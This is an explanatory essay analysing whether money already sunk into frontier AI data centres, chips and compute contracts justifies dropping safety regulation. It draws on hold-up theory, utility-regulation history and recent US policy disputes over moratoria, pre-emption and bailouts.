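# Sunk investment as an argument against safety regulation of frontier AI

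## What sunk investment is and how frontier AI came to have so much of it

Sunk investment is money that a firm has spent on something it could not resell for what it paid. Nearly all the money in a half-dug railway tunnel is sunk because the tunnel has no buyer, whereas an empty office tower can be sold at some price. Governments often change rules after firms have spent heavily under the old ones, and an industry facing a new safety rule tends to argue that it has already invested too much for the rules to change. Tobacco companies, telephone and cable operators, coal companies and electric utilities have argued this way. The same argument now comes up over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

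Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone expect to spend more than $700bn on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026. Whether that is a reason to drop a safety rule depends on what firms lose when the rule is introduced, which is easier to see with one imaginary data centre than with the industry's totals.

### One data centre

A company spends $10bn on a data centre, a building full of computers that train and run AI models. Over its working life the centre would earn $12bn after running costs. (All amounts are present values, meaning what future money is worth today.) If the company changed its mind just after opening, it could sell the chips, the building and the grid connection for $3bn. The remaining $7bn is its sunk cost, the part of past spending that it cannot recover by selling the asset or putting it to another use.

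Economists also describe this situation in terms of earnings. An asset's quasi-rent is what it earns in its present use minus what it would earn in its next best use. For this centre, that is $12bn minus $3bn, or $9bn.

Now the government brings in a safety rule that cuts the centre's lifetime earnings to $8bn. The owner does not close it, since running it still brings in $8bn and selling it brings in $3bn. But the owner is worse off:

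| $bn | Without the rule | With the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of building | −10 | −10 |
| Lifetime earnings | 12 | 8 |
| Owner's overall result | +2 | −2 |

The rule costs the owner $4bn. The $10bn construction cost appears in both columns, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. If the centre had cost $5bn or $20bn to build, the difference would still be $4bn. A regulator should weigh that $4bn against the harm the rule prevents.

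Suppose the rule prevents $6bn of harm. Its benefit then exceeds its cost by $2bn. A regulator who compared the $6bn with the $10bn would drop the rule, and the public would suffer $6bn of harm to save the owner $4bn. But if the rule prevents only $3bn of harm, it costs more than it achieves. This is true even though the money is already gone, because the $4bn is future earnings, which the owner still stands to lose.

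The $4bn is the owner's loss and only a first estimate of society's. Society's loss is smaller if some customers move to another data centre that complies more cheaply, because that data centre's earnings offset part of the owner's loss. It is larger if customers lose a service worth more to them than its price. In neither case is the $10bn part of the loss.

A harsher rule could close the centre. If permitted earnings fell below $3bn, the owner would do better to sell, and the loss would reach $9bn, the whole of the quasi-rent. The loss could be even larger, because a rule that covers every data centre also lowers what buyers would pay for the chips. A stranded asset is one that loses much of its value before the end of its planned life because rules, technology or demand changed. Both losses count as stranding, though the mild rule removes a third of the centre's value and the harsh one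 at least three-quarters.

The same numbers show why investors worry about governments. Before construction, the company can walk away from bad terms. Afterwards it will accept any terms that leave it more than $3bn. Hold-up means worsening an investor's terms after the investor has spent the money and cannot withdraw it.

### Waste, deterrence and rivals abroad

People who oppose a rule on investment grounds often treat three claims as one: money already spent would be wasted, firms would invest less in future, and competitors in other countries would gain. Each claim needs its own evidence, and only the first is the sunk-investment argument.

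In the example, the waste claim as people usually put it is mostly wrong, because the owner spent $10bn and still gets $8bn back. The $4bn loss is a real cost, though, and may also raise a question of fairness, since the owner built under rules that allowed more.

Deterrence concerns a centre that nobody has built yet. A company that knows about the rule beforehand compares $8bn of earnings with $10bn of cost and does not build. It forgoes the $2bn profit it would have made without the rule, which is half of what the rule costs the owner of a finished centre, because the company keeps its $10bn. A company that only suspects a rule might come has to estimate its probability, *p*. Expected earnings in billions of dollars are then 12 − 4*p*, which exceeds the $10bn cost as long as *p* is below one half. If earnings without the rule were $10.5bn instead of $12bn, and the rule still reduced them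 by $4bn, a probability above one in eight would be enough to stop the project. How much a rule deters therefore depends on profit margins and on what investors expect. Past spending matters only because a government that treated the last investors badly may do so again.

The argument about foreign rivals depends on different facts, such as whether foreign firms face a similar rule, whether customers can switch to them, and whether the harm would then happen anyway. Its strength does not depend on how much domestic firms have already spent, so citing hundreds of billions in past spending does not strengthen a warning about foreign competitors.

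### How the spending grew

Frontier AI came to need so much capital because its developers found that models improve fairly predictably when trained on more data with more compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models, and the chips and data centres that supply it). Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they take. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2×10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at about 2×10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold increase. He thought another jump of that size possible by 2030, at a cumulative cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Spending rose too. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, the largest training investment in 2017 was $600,000, and by 2024 the most capable models cost over $100m each.

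Training is no longer the only stage at which more computing power improves AI models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for a group of more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes large gains from letting models use more computing power while they work out an answer. According to the report, developers are betting that computing power will remain important. Chips used to answer customers' questions can still earn revenue under a rule that restricts only training.

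The spending is mainly capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (Axios, 2026) puts the combined capex of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $359bn in 2025, up from $31bn a decade earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) uses the four firms' October earnings reports to calculate that they now expect to spend $720bn to $740bn in 2026. Their lifetime total has passed $2tn, about two-fifths of it spent since the start of 2025.

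Other totals for 2026 differ mostly because they include different companies. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds SpaceX, which now contains Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and gives a total of up to $828bn. The research firm TrendForce counts nine firms, four of them Chinese, and gets $957bn (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). About $800bn is a reasonable round figure for the biggest American spenders. It somewhat overstates their AI spending, since the companies report capex for everything they do. Of the $78.7bn that Amazon spent in the third quarter, for example, $51.1bn went to its cloud division.

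Comparing past with future spending is more useful for assessing the sunk-investment argument. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts spending at about $2tn for 2020 through 2026 and about $4.6tn for 2027 through 2030. If those forecasts hold, about 70% of the total has not been spent yet. None of that money is sunk, and for most of it the question is whether a rule announced now would deter companies from spending it.

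### What the capital consists of

The main investments are chips and buildings, which age at very different speeds. About 65% of Google's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for six years. The other 35% went to data centres, which last seven to 40 years, according to the earnings call Fitzgerald quotes. How much of the $3bn resale value in the example is realistic depends on how long the chips actually last and who else could use them.

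Firms mostly secure power by signing long contracts instead of buying equipment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in its filing to go public that it has entered arrangements for dedicated power plants. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, takes this and Anthropic's plans for its own data centres as a sign that AI labs are turning into hyperscalers. Separate published totals for power contracts are hard to find because companies tend to include them in their general commitments.

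Those commitments are now larger than a year's capex. At the end of September 2026, Google alone had $924bn of future purchase commitments, plus $152bn in other obligations and leases that had not yet begun. *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) had put Google's figure at $811bn in August. Anthropic disclosed $895.4bn of commitments in its amended filing of November 2, 2026, most of it for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a further $150bn to $175bn of estimated compute payments outside that total. If its revenue stayed at the third quarter's $17bn, Anthropic would need about 13 years to take in $895bn, though its revenue was still growing by 47% a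 quarter.

Anthropic signed multi-year compute deals because they were cheaper. It told investors that compute on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than compute on multi-year deals, and it blamed short-term contracts for most of its $567m operating loss that quarter. A lab that wants the lower price has to commit to buying compute for years. Anthropic's customers, however, can stop buying at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

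A commitment to spend is sunk only to the extent that the buyer cannot get out of it, and that amount can be far below the headline figure. According to InterCapital, an investment site, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25bn a month until May 2029, up to $45bn in all, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice. If that is right, a rule that made the capacity useless would cost Anthropic about three months' payments, or $3.75bn. Adding up different firms' commitments can also count the same machines twice, such as when a lab promises to rent from a cloud company and the cloud company orders chips to serve that lab.

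The hyperscalers used to pay for everything out of profits, but capex will take nearly all of their operating cash flow this year, according to *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026). Asianet Newsable, citing Reuters, reports that Morgan Stanley expects AI companies to issue about $570bn of debt in 2026. Borrowing does not add to the capital at stake, since it pays for the same chips and buildings, but it changes who loses. Suppose the owner of the $10bn centre had borrowed $9bn. Without the rule, the lender gets its $9bn and the owner keeps $3bn. With the rule, the centre earns $8bn, so the lender is $1bn short and the owner has nothing. The total loss is still $4bn and the centre still runs, perhaps under a new owner, but now a bank or a bond fund also has reason to oppose the rule.

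Trained models are the least visible form of sunk investment. Most of a model's cost is chip time, so it largely overlaps with the compute totals above. The developer cannot resell that time after the training run. A developer that is barred from releasing a finished model can still use it internally or train other models on its output, but otherwise the whole cost is sunk.

### The rules at issue

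Bengio and colleagues found that, as of February 2026, most risk management by AI developers was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some of it into law. Proposed safety rules fall roughly into compute rules, which depend on how much computing power someone uses or owns, and capability rules, which depend on what a model can do.

The most familiar compute rule is a training-compute threshold. Developers who train a model with more than a set number of FLOP take on extra duties, such as notifying the government, testing the model and securing it against theft. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵. Regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but Belfield explains that regulators settled on compute, a crude measure, because developers know it before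 training and often discover dangerous abilities only afterwards. He expects the cost of complying to be a small fraction of the cost of development, which would make a plain threshold much milder than the rule in the data-centre example.

Approval before release goes further, barring the developer from putting a model on the market until a regulator is satisfied that it is safe, as with new drugs and aircraft. *Certified Safe* sets out a version that begins earlier, in which a firm would need authorisation before starting a training run above the threshold. During training, the firm and the regulator would agree on what the model must demonstrate and by which experiments. If the model passed, the regulator would issue conditions for its use. The timing matters for sunk cost because a developer refused at release has already paid for the training run, while one refused authorisation to train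 has not.

A capability ceiling forbids models above a set level of ability, either in general or in a particular field such as designing pathogens or breaking into computer systems. Developers can use as much compute as they like, provided their models stay below that level. This would reduce the value of further training, and therefore the revenue the newest chips can generate, by an amount that depends on how high the ceiling is.

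A limit on total compute caps how many chips a company or country may own, or how much computing it may do in a year, whatever the purpose. A compute threshold instead attaches duties to a single large training run. Of the rules discussed here, a limit is the most likely to leave finished data centres idle, if the cap is below what firms have already built.

Construction moratoria temporarily stop new data centres from being built, often in one state or county, and local worries about electricity and water can motivate them as much as AI safety does. They have little effect on the finished centre in the example, which may even earn more than $12bn because computing power becomes scarcer. The losses fall on firms partway through a project, which already have land and permits and have ordered equipment.

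A pause halts the training of new frontier models, or of models above some size, for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions. Firms could still sell their existing models, so their chips would keep earning some revenue unless the pause also covered use. If it did, its length would matter a great deal. Google writes off its servers over about six years, so an idle year would use up roughly a sixth of a server's accounting life.

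## The claim that the economy now depends on AI investment

In the data-centre example, only the owner and its lender lost money. Many opponents of AI rules now argue more broadly that AI spending has grown so large that slowing it would hurt people who neither own data centres nor lend to their owners. The best-known version of this argument comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency (the "AI czar") until March 2026 and then stayed on as a member of the president's council of science advisers.

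### What Sacks and Palihapitiya said

On November 24, 2025, Sacks wrote on X that a reversal in AI-related investment would risk a recession. He cited a Wall Street Journal report that such investment accounted for nearly half of US GDP growth in the first half of the year, and added: "We can't afford to go backwards." (Asianet Newsable gave the share as nearly half of GDP itself, an obvious slip.)

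On May 3, 2026, Trump's former AI czar wrote that "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is," and that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy." He put AI at 75% of GDP growth in the first quarter. *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) compares this claim with the official figures. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2%, and business spending on information-processing equipment, software and research contributed 1.52 points of that, so the 75% figure holds only if all of this spending counts as AI. Business investment as a whole contributed only 1.48 points, so other business investment must have shrunk.

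Sacks also said he had long expected AI capital spending to add two percentage points to growth in 2026, and cited a Morgan Stanley report that put the figure at 2.5 points, rising to more than three in 2027. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen reposted this with the comment "Co-sign."

Part of the case is that the rest of the economy is weak. According to Bove, the US added only 156,000 jobs in 2025 and would have lost jobs without hiring in health care. If little else is growing, nothing else can make up for a fall in AI investment.

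Chamath Palihapitiya, another venture capitalist, made a different prediction on August 21, 2026, on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts with Sacks. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) quotes him as warning that, under overly restrictive rules, foreign direct investment in the United States would "go off of a cliff". Foreign direct investment is money that foreign companies put into American businesses and facilities. It excludes domestic spending by companies like Amazon and Google, which makes up most of the AI build-out, and includes much that is unrelated to AI.

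Palihapitiya drew a comparison with China, where he said a government crackdown on technology companies had driven capital away. Summify's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a machine-made summary of the episode, lists Coca-Cola and Pfizer among the companies that could move their investment abroad. He was thus worried about hold-up across a whole country, with investors in other industries expecting the same treatment as those in AI.

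### How a rule could reach people who never invested

GDP counts new equipment and buildings in the year when firms buy them, so AI investment adds to growth only when it rises. If AI spending in an imaginary $30tn economy goes from $400bn to $700bn in a year, the extra $300bn adds one percentage point to growth, leaving aside imported chips, which don't count towards GDP. If firms spend $700bn again the next year, AI spending adds nothing to growth, and if they go back to $400bn, it takes a point off. A rule that stopped AI spending from rising could therefore slow the economy even if it didn't cut that spending.

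Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) introduces a paper in which the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3tn of AI investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year. That is a larger share of the economy than the country put into railways, highways or telecommunications during their booms.

The effect reaches households through share prices. Investors pay a lot for AI companies' shares because they expect large profits later. A rule that lowers those expected profits brings prices down as soon as investors believe it is coming, even before data centres lose any customers. Many households own the shares through pensions and index funds, and people spend less when they feel poorer, so shops and restaurants lose some trade. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, gives the standard estimate that each dollar lost on the stock market reduces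 consumer spending by about two cents.

AI companies now borrow heavily, so a fall in AI investment could also spread through lenders, because a bank that loses money on a data centre has less to lend to a housebuilder or a factory. Builders and electricians would feel a slowdown first. The American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group whose estimate Bove reports, counted nearly 2,800 American data centres announced or under construction and expected them to create almost 700,000 permanent jobs and 4.7 million temporary ones.

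If all these steps hold, a regulator who counts only the owner's $4bn undercounts the cost of the rule. Some of the extra losses would be brief, since an electrician who loses one contract may soon find another, but others would last longer.

All the harms in this chain would happen in the future. Past spending matters only because it gave so many people a stake in what happens next. Shareholders have already paid today's prices, and lenders have already made the loans. A country that had built fewer data centres would have less to lose from the same rule.

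The argument is stronger against rules that would slow investment more. Sacks wrote of a "reversal" and of "stopping progress", but most safety rules would cause neither. Developers can notify the government of a large training run without cancelling any construction. A long pause in training or a tight limit on total compute might well stop projects. Someone who accepts every step of the argument could therefore support a notification rule and oppose a long pause or a tight compute limit.

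### The bailout dispute

If a collapse in AI spending would hurt everyone, the government has a reason to rescue AI companies as well as a reason not to regulate them. Many people read Sacks's November 2025 post as an argument for a rescue, partly because OpenAI had raised the subject of government support less than three weeks earlier.

On November 5, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company wanted banks, private equity and a federal "backstop" or "guarantee" to help finance its data centres. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes her describing a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast released the same day that he expected AI's economic impact to be so large that "the government ends up as the insurer of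 last resort".

Friar softened her position later that day, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop (Newsio, 2025). Sacks still responded the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". The US had at least five major frontier companies, he wrote, and "If one fails, others will take its place." Altman then wrote in a long post, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" (*Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*). On November 7, unnamed officials told Bloomberg that the administration had no plans to consider a backstop (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

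Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was not reassured. In a letter to Sacks and another White House official, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she cited OpenAI's written requests for the administration to extend a chip-manufacturing tax credit to AI data centres and to provide loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, a law for building up strategic industries. She suspected OpenAI of entangling itself with the wider economy "so the government has no choice but to step in with public funds". Warren agreed with Sacks that AI companies' troubles could spread, but she saw this as a danger that the companies were creating.

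Six days after her letter of November 18, Sacks posted that the country could not afford to go backwards. The AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote in *A tale of two AI capitalisms* that the post "seemed to be laying the groundwork for bailout", and asked what had happened in the 18 days since Sacks ruled one out. Sacks replied on November 25: "Puzzled that anyone could interpret this post as supporting a bailout." He said he had already opposed one and did not believe AI companies needed it.

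Sacks's two posts are consistent. The first was about one company failing, in which case its rivals can take over its customers and chips. The second was about the whole industry cutting back at once, when there may be no rival able to step in. But governments have rescued banks in that second situation, and "too big to fail" means that a failure would harm so many bystanders that the state has to prevent it. Sacks supplied the premise for a bailout but rejected the conclusion. Marcus's only evidence of a bailout plan was the wording and the timing, so his reading is better as a warning about where the premise could lead than as an account of what Sacks wanted.

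Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, rejected the comparison with banks, arguing that nothing in the technology industry is too big to fail and that failure is one of Silicon Valley's defining features. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, was less sure, because OpenAI had signed infrastructure, chip and partnership deals across so much of the American economy that its failure was starting to seem unthinkable.

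### Its use against particular measures

Opponents of AI rules were already making economic objections before Sacks's posts. Those objections have usually been about future investment or competition with China, and seldom about money already spent.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest AI companies to document and review the safety of their most advanced models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the opposition. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they were concerned about "the effect this legislation could have on the innovation economy of California". An OpenAI executive said the bill might slow progress, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it ill-informed. These objections were about companies' future activity in California. Anthropic,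 which would have had to comply, told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill.

The main argument for federal law or policy that overrides state AI laws (pre-emption) was competition with China. In June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, Sacks told an Amazon conference that about 1,000 AI bills were going through state legislatures and that China was perhaps three to six months behind the United States, according to CIO Dive. "We've got to let the private sector cook," he said. He also appealed to future gains, estimating that AI would raise GDP growth to 4% or 5%. At Davos in January 2026, two months after his recession post, he again raised competition with China. With 1,200 different state laws, he said, "I worry that we could lose the AI race" (Fortune,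 2026).

One argument against US chip export rules, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, is that foreign customers who cannot buy American chips will buy from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, and may stay with it. At the same Amazon conference, Sacks said he wanted the world to adopt American technology, and that if Huawei had 80% of the market in five years, "that means we lost." Supporters of the rules also appeal to competition with China, because they want to slow Chinese AI development by keeping the best chips out of the country. The claim that AI investment holds up the American economy has little bearing on either view, since export rules leave data centres in the United States free to run and expand.

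The claim matters most for data-centre moratoria, which directly stop some of the spending that GDP counts. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for an immediate national moratorium, to last until the country had what Ocasio-Cortez called a framework for AI's "existential harm" (Office of Senator Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, Sanders was asked whether he knew that stopping all AI data centres tomorrow would put the economy "into an immediate recession". He replied that the companies should have thought of that before they invested (Tangermann, *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*, 2026). *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession* (Bolt, 2026) treats this as an admission against his own bill. The question put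 to Sanders comes closest to an argument from past spending of all the objections to AI measures covered here, because it assumes that the economy already depends on the build-out.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year moratorium on new large data centres in July 2026, the first to cover a whole state. Her critics said investment would go elsewhere. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, predicted "lost investment, fewer jobs, diminished tax revenues" in *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* (2026). Harsanyi's *Luddites Are Winning the Data Center Debate* (2026) said that a single large centre brings in billions of dollars, and that in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the country, revenue from them equalled 95% of the county's operating budget. In *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums*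 (2026), Aracich, the president of a Long Island building-trades council, objected that the policy put Long Island at a disadvantage in competing with other parts of the United States.

Unlike most arguments against AI rules, this one has a constituency among building workers. Bernstein and Bloom (2026), in *The Data Center Pause We Need*, cite a Wall Street Journal report that unions and construction groups were threatening to withhold support from candidates who opposed data-centre projects. Bernstein and Bloom still favour a pause, which they would use to negotiate agreements among developers, unions and the communities where the centres are built.

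Palihapitiya's warning came during an argument about another measure, an industry body that would test AI models before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported the idea. Sacks called it a "Trojan horse" for compulsory regulation, which he said models with freely downloadable weights could not satisfy because nobody can withdraw them after release. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sacks said Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down by themselves and that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI developers. A voluntary slowdown would reduce AI spending as much as a compulsory one of the same size, so Sacks's objection to an approval regime cannot rest on lost growth alone. It also depends on his view that regulators would favour the largest companies and shut out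 open models.

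## The case for protecting investors who built under the old rules

Someone who doubts that the whole economy depends on AI may still think a government should be slow to change the rules for companies that have already built under the old ones. The economic reason is that investors who expect bad treatment will invest less. There is also a moral reason, which would apply even if none of the investors planned to invest again.

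### Hold-up in the $10bn data centre

A company knows before it builds a data centre that the government can worsen the terms once it is finished without losing the service, because the company will then accept anything above the $3bn resale value.

As the example showed, the company builds only if it puts the chance of the safety rule that leaves it $8bn of earnings at one half or less. Harsher rules put it off sooner:

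| Earnings the rule leaves | Owner's loss | Highest probability at which the company builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $8bn | $4bn | 50% |
| $6bn | $6bn | 33% |
| Just over $3bn | Just under $9bn | 22% |

Few governments would go as far as the bottom row, but an investor who sees nothing to prevent it has to give it some weight.

Fear of a rule can also make a project more expensive without stopping it. If the $8bn rule had a three in four chance of taking effect, the company would build only if the centre could earn $13bn without the rule, because 13 − 4 × ¾ = 10. Customers would pay the extra $1bn through higher prices, even if the rule never took effect.

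A government that wants data centres could promise not to introduce the rule. But once the company has built them, the government has less reason to keep the promise. The company can foresee this, so it will give the promise less weight unless something holds the government to it.

The damage this does depends on what the rule is for. Suppose the government makes the centre cut its prices, which moves $4bn from the owner to its customers. The country as a whole loses nothing. But a company that expected the price cut would not build, and the country would lose the $2bn that the centre was worth beyond its cost.

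A safety rule is different. Suppose the centre does $6bn of harm unless the rule stops it. Without the rule, the centre leaves the country $4bn worse off (a $2bn profit minus $6bn of harm). With the rule, it leaves the country $2bn worse off. The country does best if nobody builds it, so in this case the fear of regulation is useful. Any rule that prevents more harm than it costs deters only projects that would have been a loss to the country, provided that customers and others gain little beyond what the owner earns. Investors can still object that they don't know in advance whether a government will judge the harm correctly or use safety as an excuse for something else.

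### Making a government's promise believable

Economists developed this theory mainly for utilities, such as electricity, water and telephone companies. Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, give three reasons why utilities are so exposed. Utilities' pipes and wires are worth little anywhere else. Each area has few suppliers, because duplicating a network is expensive, so people suspect them of abusing a monopoly. And nearly every voter pays utility bills. A steel mill is also hard to put to another use, but it has more competitors, and few voters know the price of steel.

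A government can win votes by holding a utility's prices just above its running costs. It does not have to seize anything, and the service continues because the company still covers those costs. If the company goes bankrupt, its creditors take over and have the same reason to keep operating. The damage appears later, as the company cuts maintenance, invests only where returns are high and quick, and chooses equipment it could use elsewhere even if the service suffers. Spiller and Tommasi expect the temptation to be greatest when an election is close, when courts and legislatures are weak, and when the industry needs little new investment.

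Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, studied telephone companies in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many kinds of regulation could work as long as something stopped officials from acting arbitrarily. Without such a restraint, they concluded, long-term investment would not happen. Some countries could offer investors enough assurance only by adopting rigid rules.

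From 1973 to 1975, Jamaica's domestic telephone company earned a real return of between 0% and 3% a year under a commission with wide discretion over prices, and it was then sold to the government. The government privatized it again in the late 1980s under much stricter rules, which Spiller describes in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*. A 25-year licence entitled the company to an after-tax return of 17.5% to 20% on shareholders' equity. If the company and the minister disagreed about prices, an arbitrator had to set prices that kept the return in that range. The value of the telephone system's fixed assets, after inflation, rose by 87% from 1987 to 1991, compared with 35% over the previous 14 years. The licence probably wasn't the only cause, since profits had already recovered by 1987 and the British company Cable & Wireless was buying control at the same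 time.

*Telecommunications regulation in Jamaica* (Spiller and Sampson, 1996) reports widespread controversy over the company's monopoly and its guaranteed return, which many people considered too high. Spiller had warned that a future government might want to renegotiate. In September 1999, 11 years into the licence, Cable & Wireless agreed with the government to dismantle the monopoly (Brown, 2002, *Telecommunications liberalization in Jamaica*).

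Argentina sold its telephone network without first setting up a strong regulator. The buyers took control in November 1990 with licences that let prices rise every month with inflation and the exchange rate. Less than five months later, a new law banned such automatic increases. Prices stayed frozen until November 1991, while the government still insisted on the service improvements the companies had promised. Spiller thinks investors had allowed for this kind of risk, since only three wanted to take over the companies and the government had raised telephone prices by more than 42% just before the handover. The buyers still made large profits, so Argentine customers paid for their government's poor reputation through higher prices from the start.

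Investors do not always need formal guarantees, however. *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) points out that investment in British telecommunications jumped after privatisation even though Britain had no constitutional protection against regulators' discretion.

AI is a harder case for the theory, because the largest American companies are spending more than $700bn this year with no promise that safety rules will stay as they are. They may think a harsh rule is unlikely, or expect to earn their money back before one arrives. The second explanation fits spending on chips, which last about six years, but not on buildings, which last 40.

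A government also has less to gain from squeezing AI companies than from squeezing a water company, because few voters worry about the price of computing power. Blocking an unpopular data centre may win more votes, but that usually happens before the money is sunk. A government that wants AI companies to keep building also has a reason to protect its reputation with investors, since about 70% of the spending forecast for 2020 to 2030 is still to come.

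Some investors may even expect the government to rescue them. The regulation scholar Stavros Gadinis, interviewed in *Hyperscalers have got a huge PR problem with data centers* (Pringle, 2026), thinks AI investment is so large a share of US GDP that the companies are "already too big to fail". If investors believe this, they think a ruinous rule is unlikely, and a further guarantee would do little to increase how much they are willing to build.

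### The regulatory contract

In the 1990s, American electricity and telephone companies objected more specifically to governments letting competitors into markets the companies had long served as monopolies. Sidak and Spulber (1996), in *Deregulatory Takings and Breach of the Regulatory Contract*, argued that this broke a bargain. Each utility had accepted limits on its prices and a duty to serve everyone in its area. In return, the state kept competitors out and gave the utility a chance to recover its investment and earn a competitive return. They concluded that a state owed the utility compensation if it let competitors in but kept the duties.

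Sidak and Spulber find this contract in statutes, commission rulings and pricing decisions rather than in a single document, and they liken a request to see it to asking an Englishman for a copy of his constitution. The economist Robert Michaels had objected that the idea was a recent invention, because regulators and courts first mentioned such a compact in 1983 and 1984. Sidak and Spulber replied with much older examples, including the franchises that cities granted to early utilities.

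They would base compensation on the fall in the company's expected earnings, minus whatever it gained from the change, rather than on the original cost of its assets. By that standard, the owner in the example could ask for at most $4bn of its $10bn.

Another economist, whom Sidak and Spulber do not name, told them that the state should not compensate utilities even if the contract existed, because investors would then stop trusting governments to protect monopolies and would spend less effort lobbying for protection. Sidak and Spulber answered that some regulation nearly always survives, and that companies that cannot trust the regulator will avoid specialised equipment even where it is the cheapest way to provide a service.

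The argument applies very poorly to AI under Sidak and Spulber's test, which requires that the state controlled entry to the market, regulated prices and imposed a duty to serve. If any of these is missing, they think the claim should probably fail. For example, steelmakers that had benefited from import controls could demand nothing if the government removed the controls. AI developers have faced none of the three conditions. Anyone with enough money can enter the market, and developers set their own prices, keep the profits and can turn customers away.

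The United States may also lack a comprehensive national framework for AI, as PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026) notes, so it is hard to say which regulator could have made the bargain. The industry is still seeking protection. OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank have formed a lobbying group whose first job is to stop states from blocking AI data centres, according to Cawley's *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (2026). The companies would have less need for the group if states had already promised not to block data centres.

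Some projects could have a better claim to protection. If a state promised a company 20 years of fixed taxes for building a data centre, the company could fairly expect the state to keep that promise. But the promise would not cover safety rules for the models running there.

Even a utility with a clear bargain with the state has a weaker claim to compensation when the state acts to prevent harm. Williams (1996), commenting on Sidak and Spulber's article *Deregulatory Takings and Breach of the Regulatory Contract* under the same title, summarises them as requiring compensation mostly where the government cannot justify its action as preventing harm. The government cannot justify letting a rival telephone company into the market that way, but it can justify barring the release of a model that would help people make pathogens.

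### Fairness to people who relied on the law

If nobody ever wanted to build another data centre, hold-up theory would give the government no reason to spare the owner of an existing one, because there would be no future investment to deter. Many people would still think the owner had been treated badly, because the owner had obeyed the law, planned a multi-year project around it, and now had to pay $4bn alone for the extra safety the public wants. Spread across all American households, the same cost would be about $30 each.

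Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, whom Sidak and Spulber quote, said that the underlying question was "upon whom the loss of the changes desired should fall". Under the fairness argument, everyone who benefits should share the loss. The government could do this by introducing the rule and compensating the owner, so the argument is not a reason to drop the rule.

Reliance on the law counts for more when it was reasonable, and permission to do something is not a promise that it will always be legal. Whether AI companies had fair warning is harder to settle than whether they had a contract. The four largest builders have done about two-fifths of all their capital spending since the start of 2025. By then the EU had put a compute threshold into its AI Act and California's legislature had passed SB 1047, so those companies knew that safety rules were a serious possibility.

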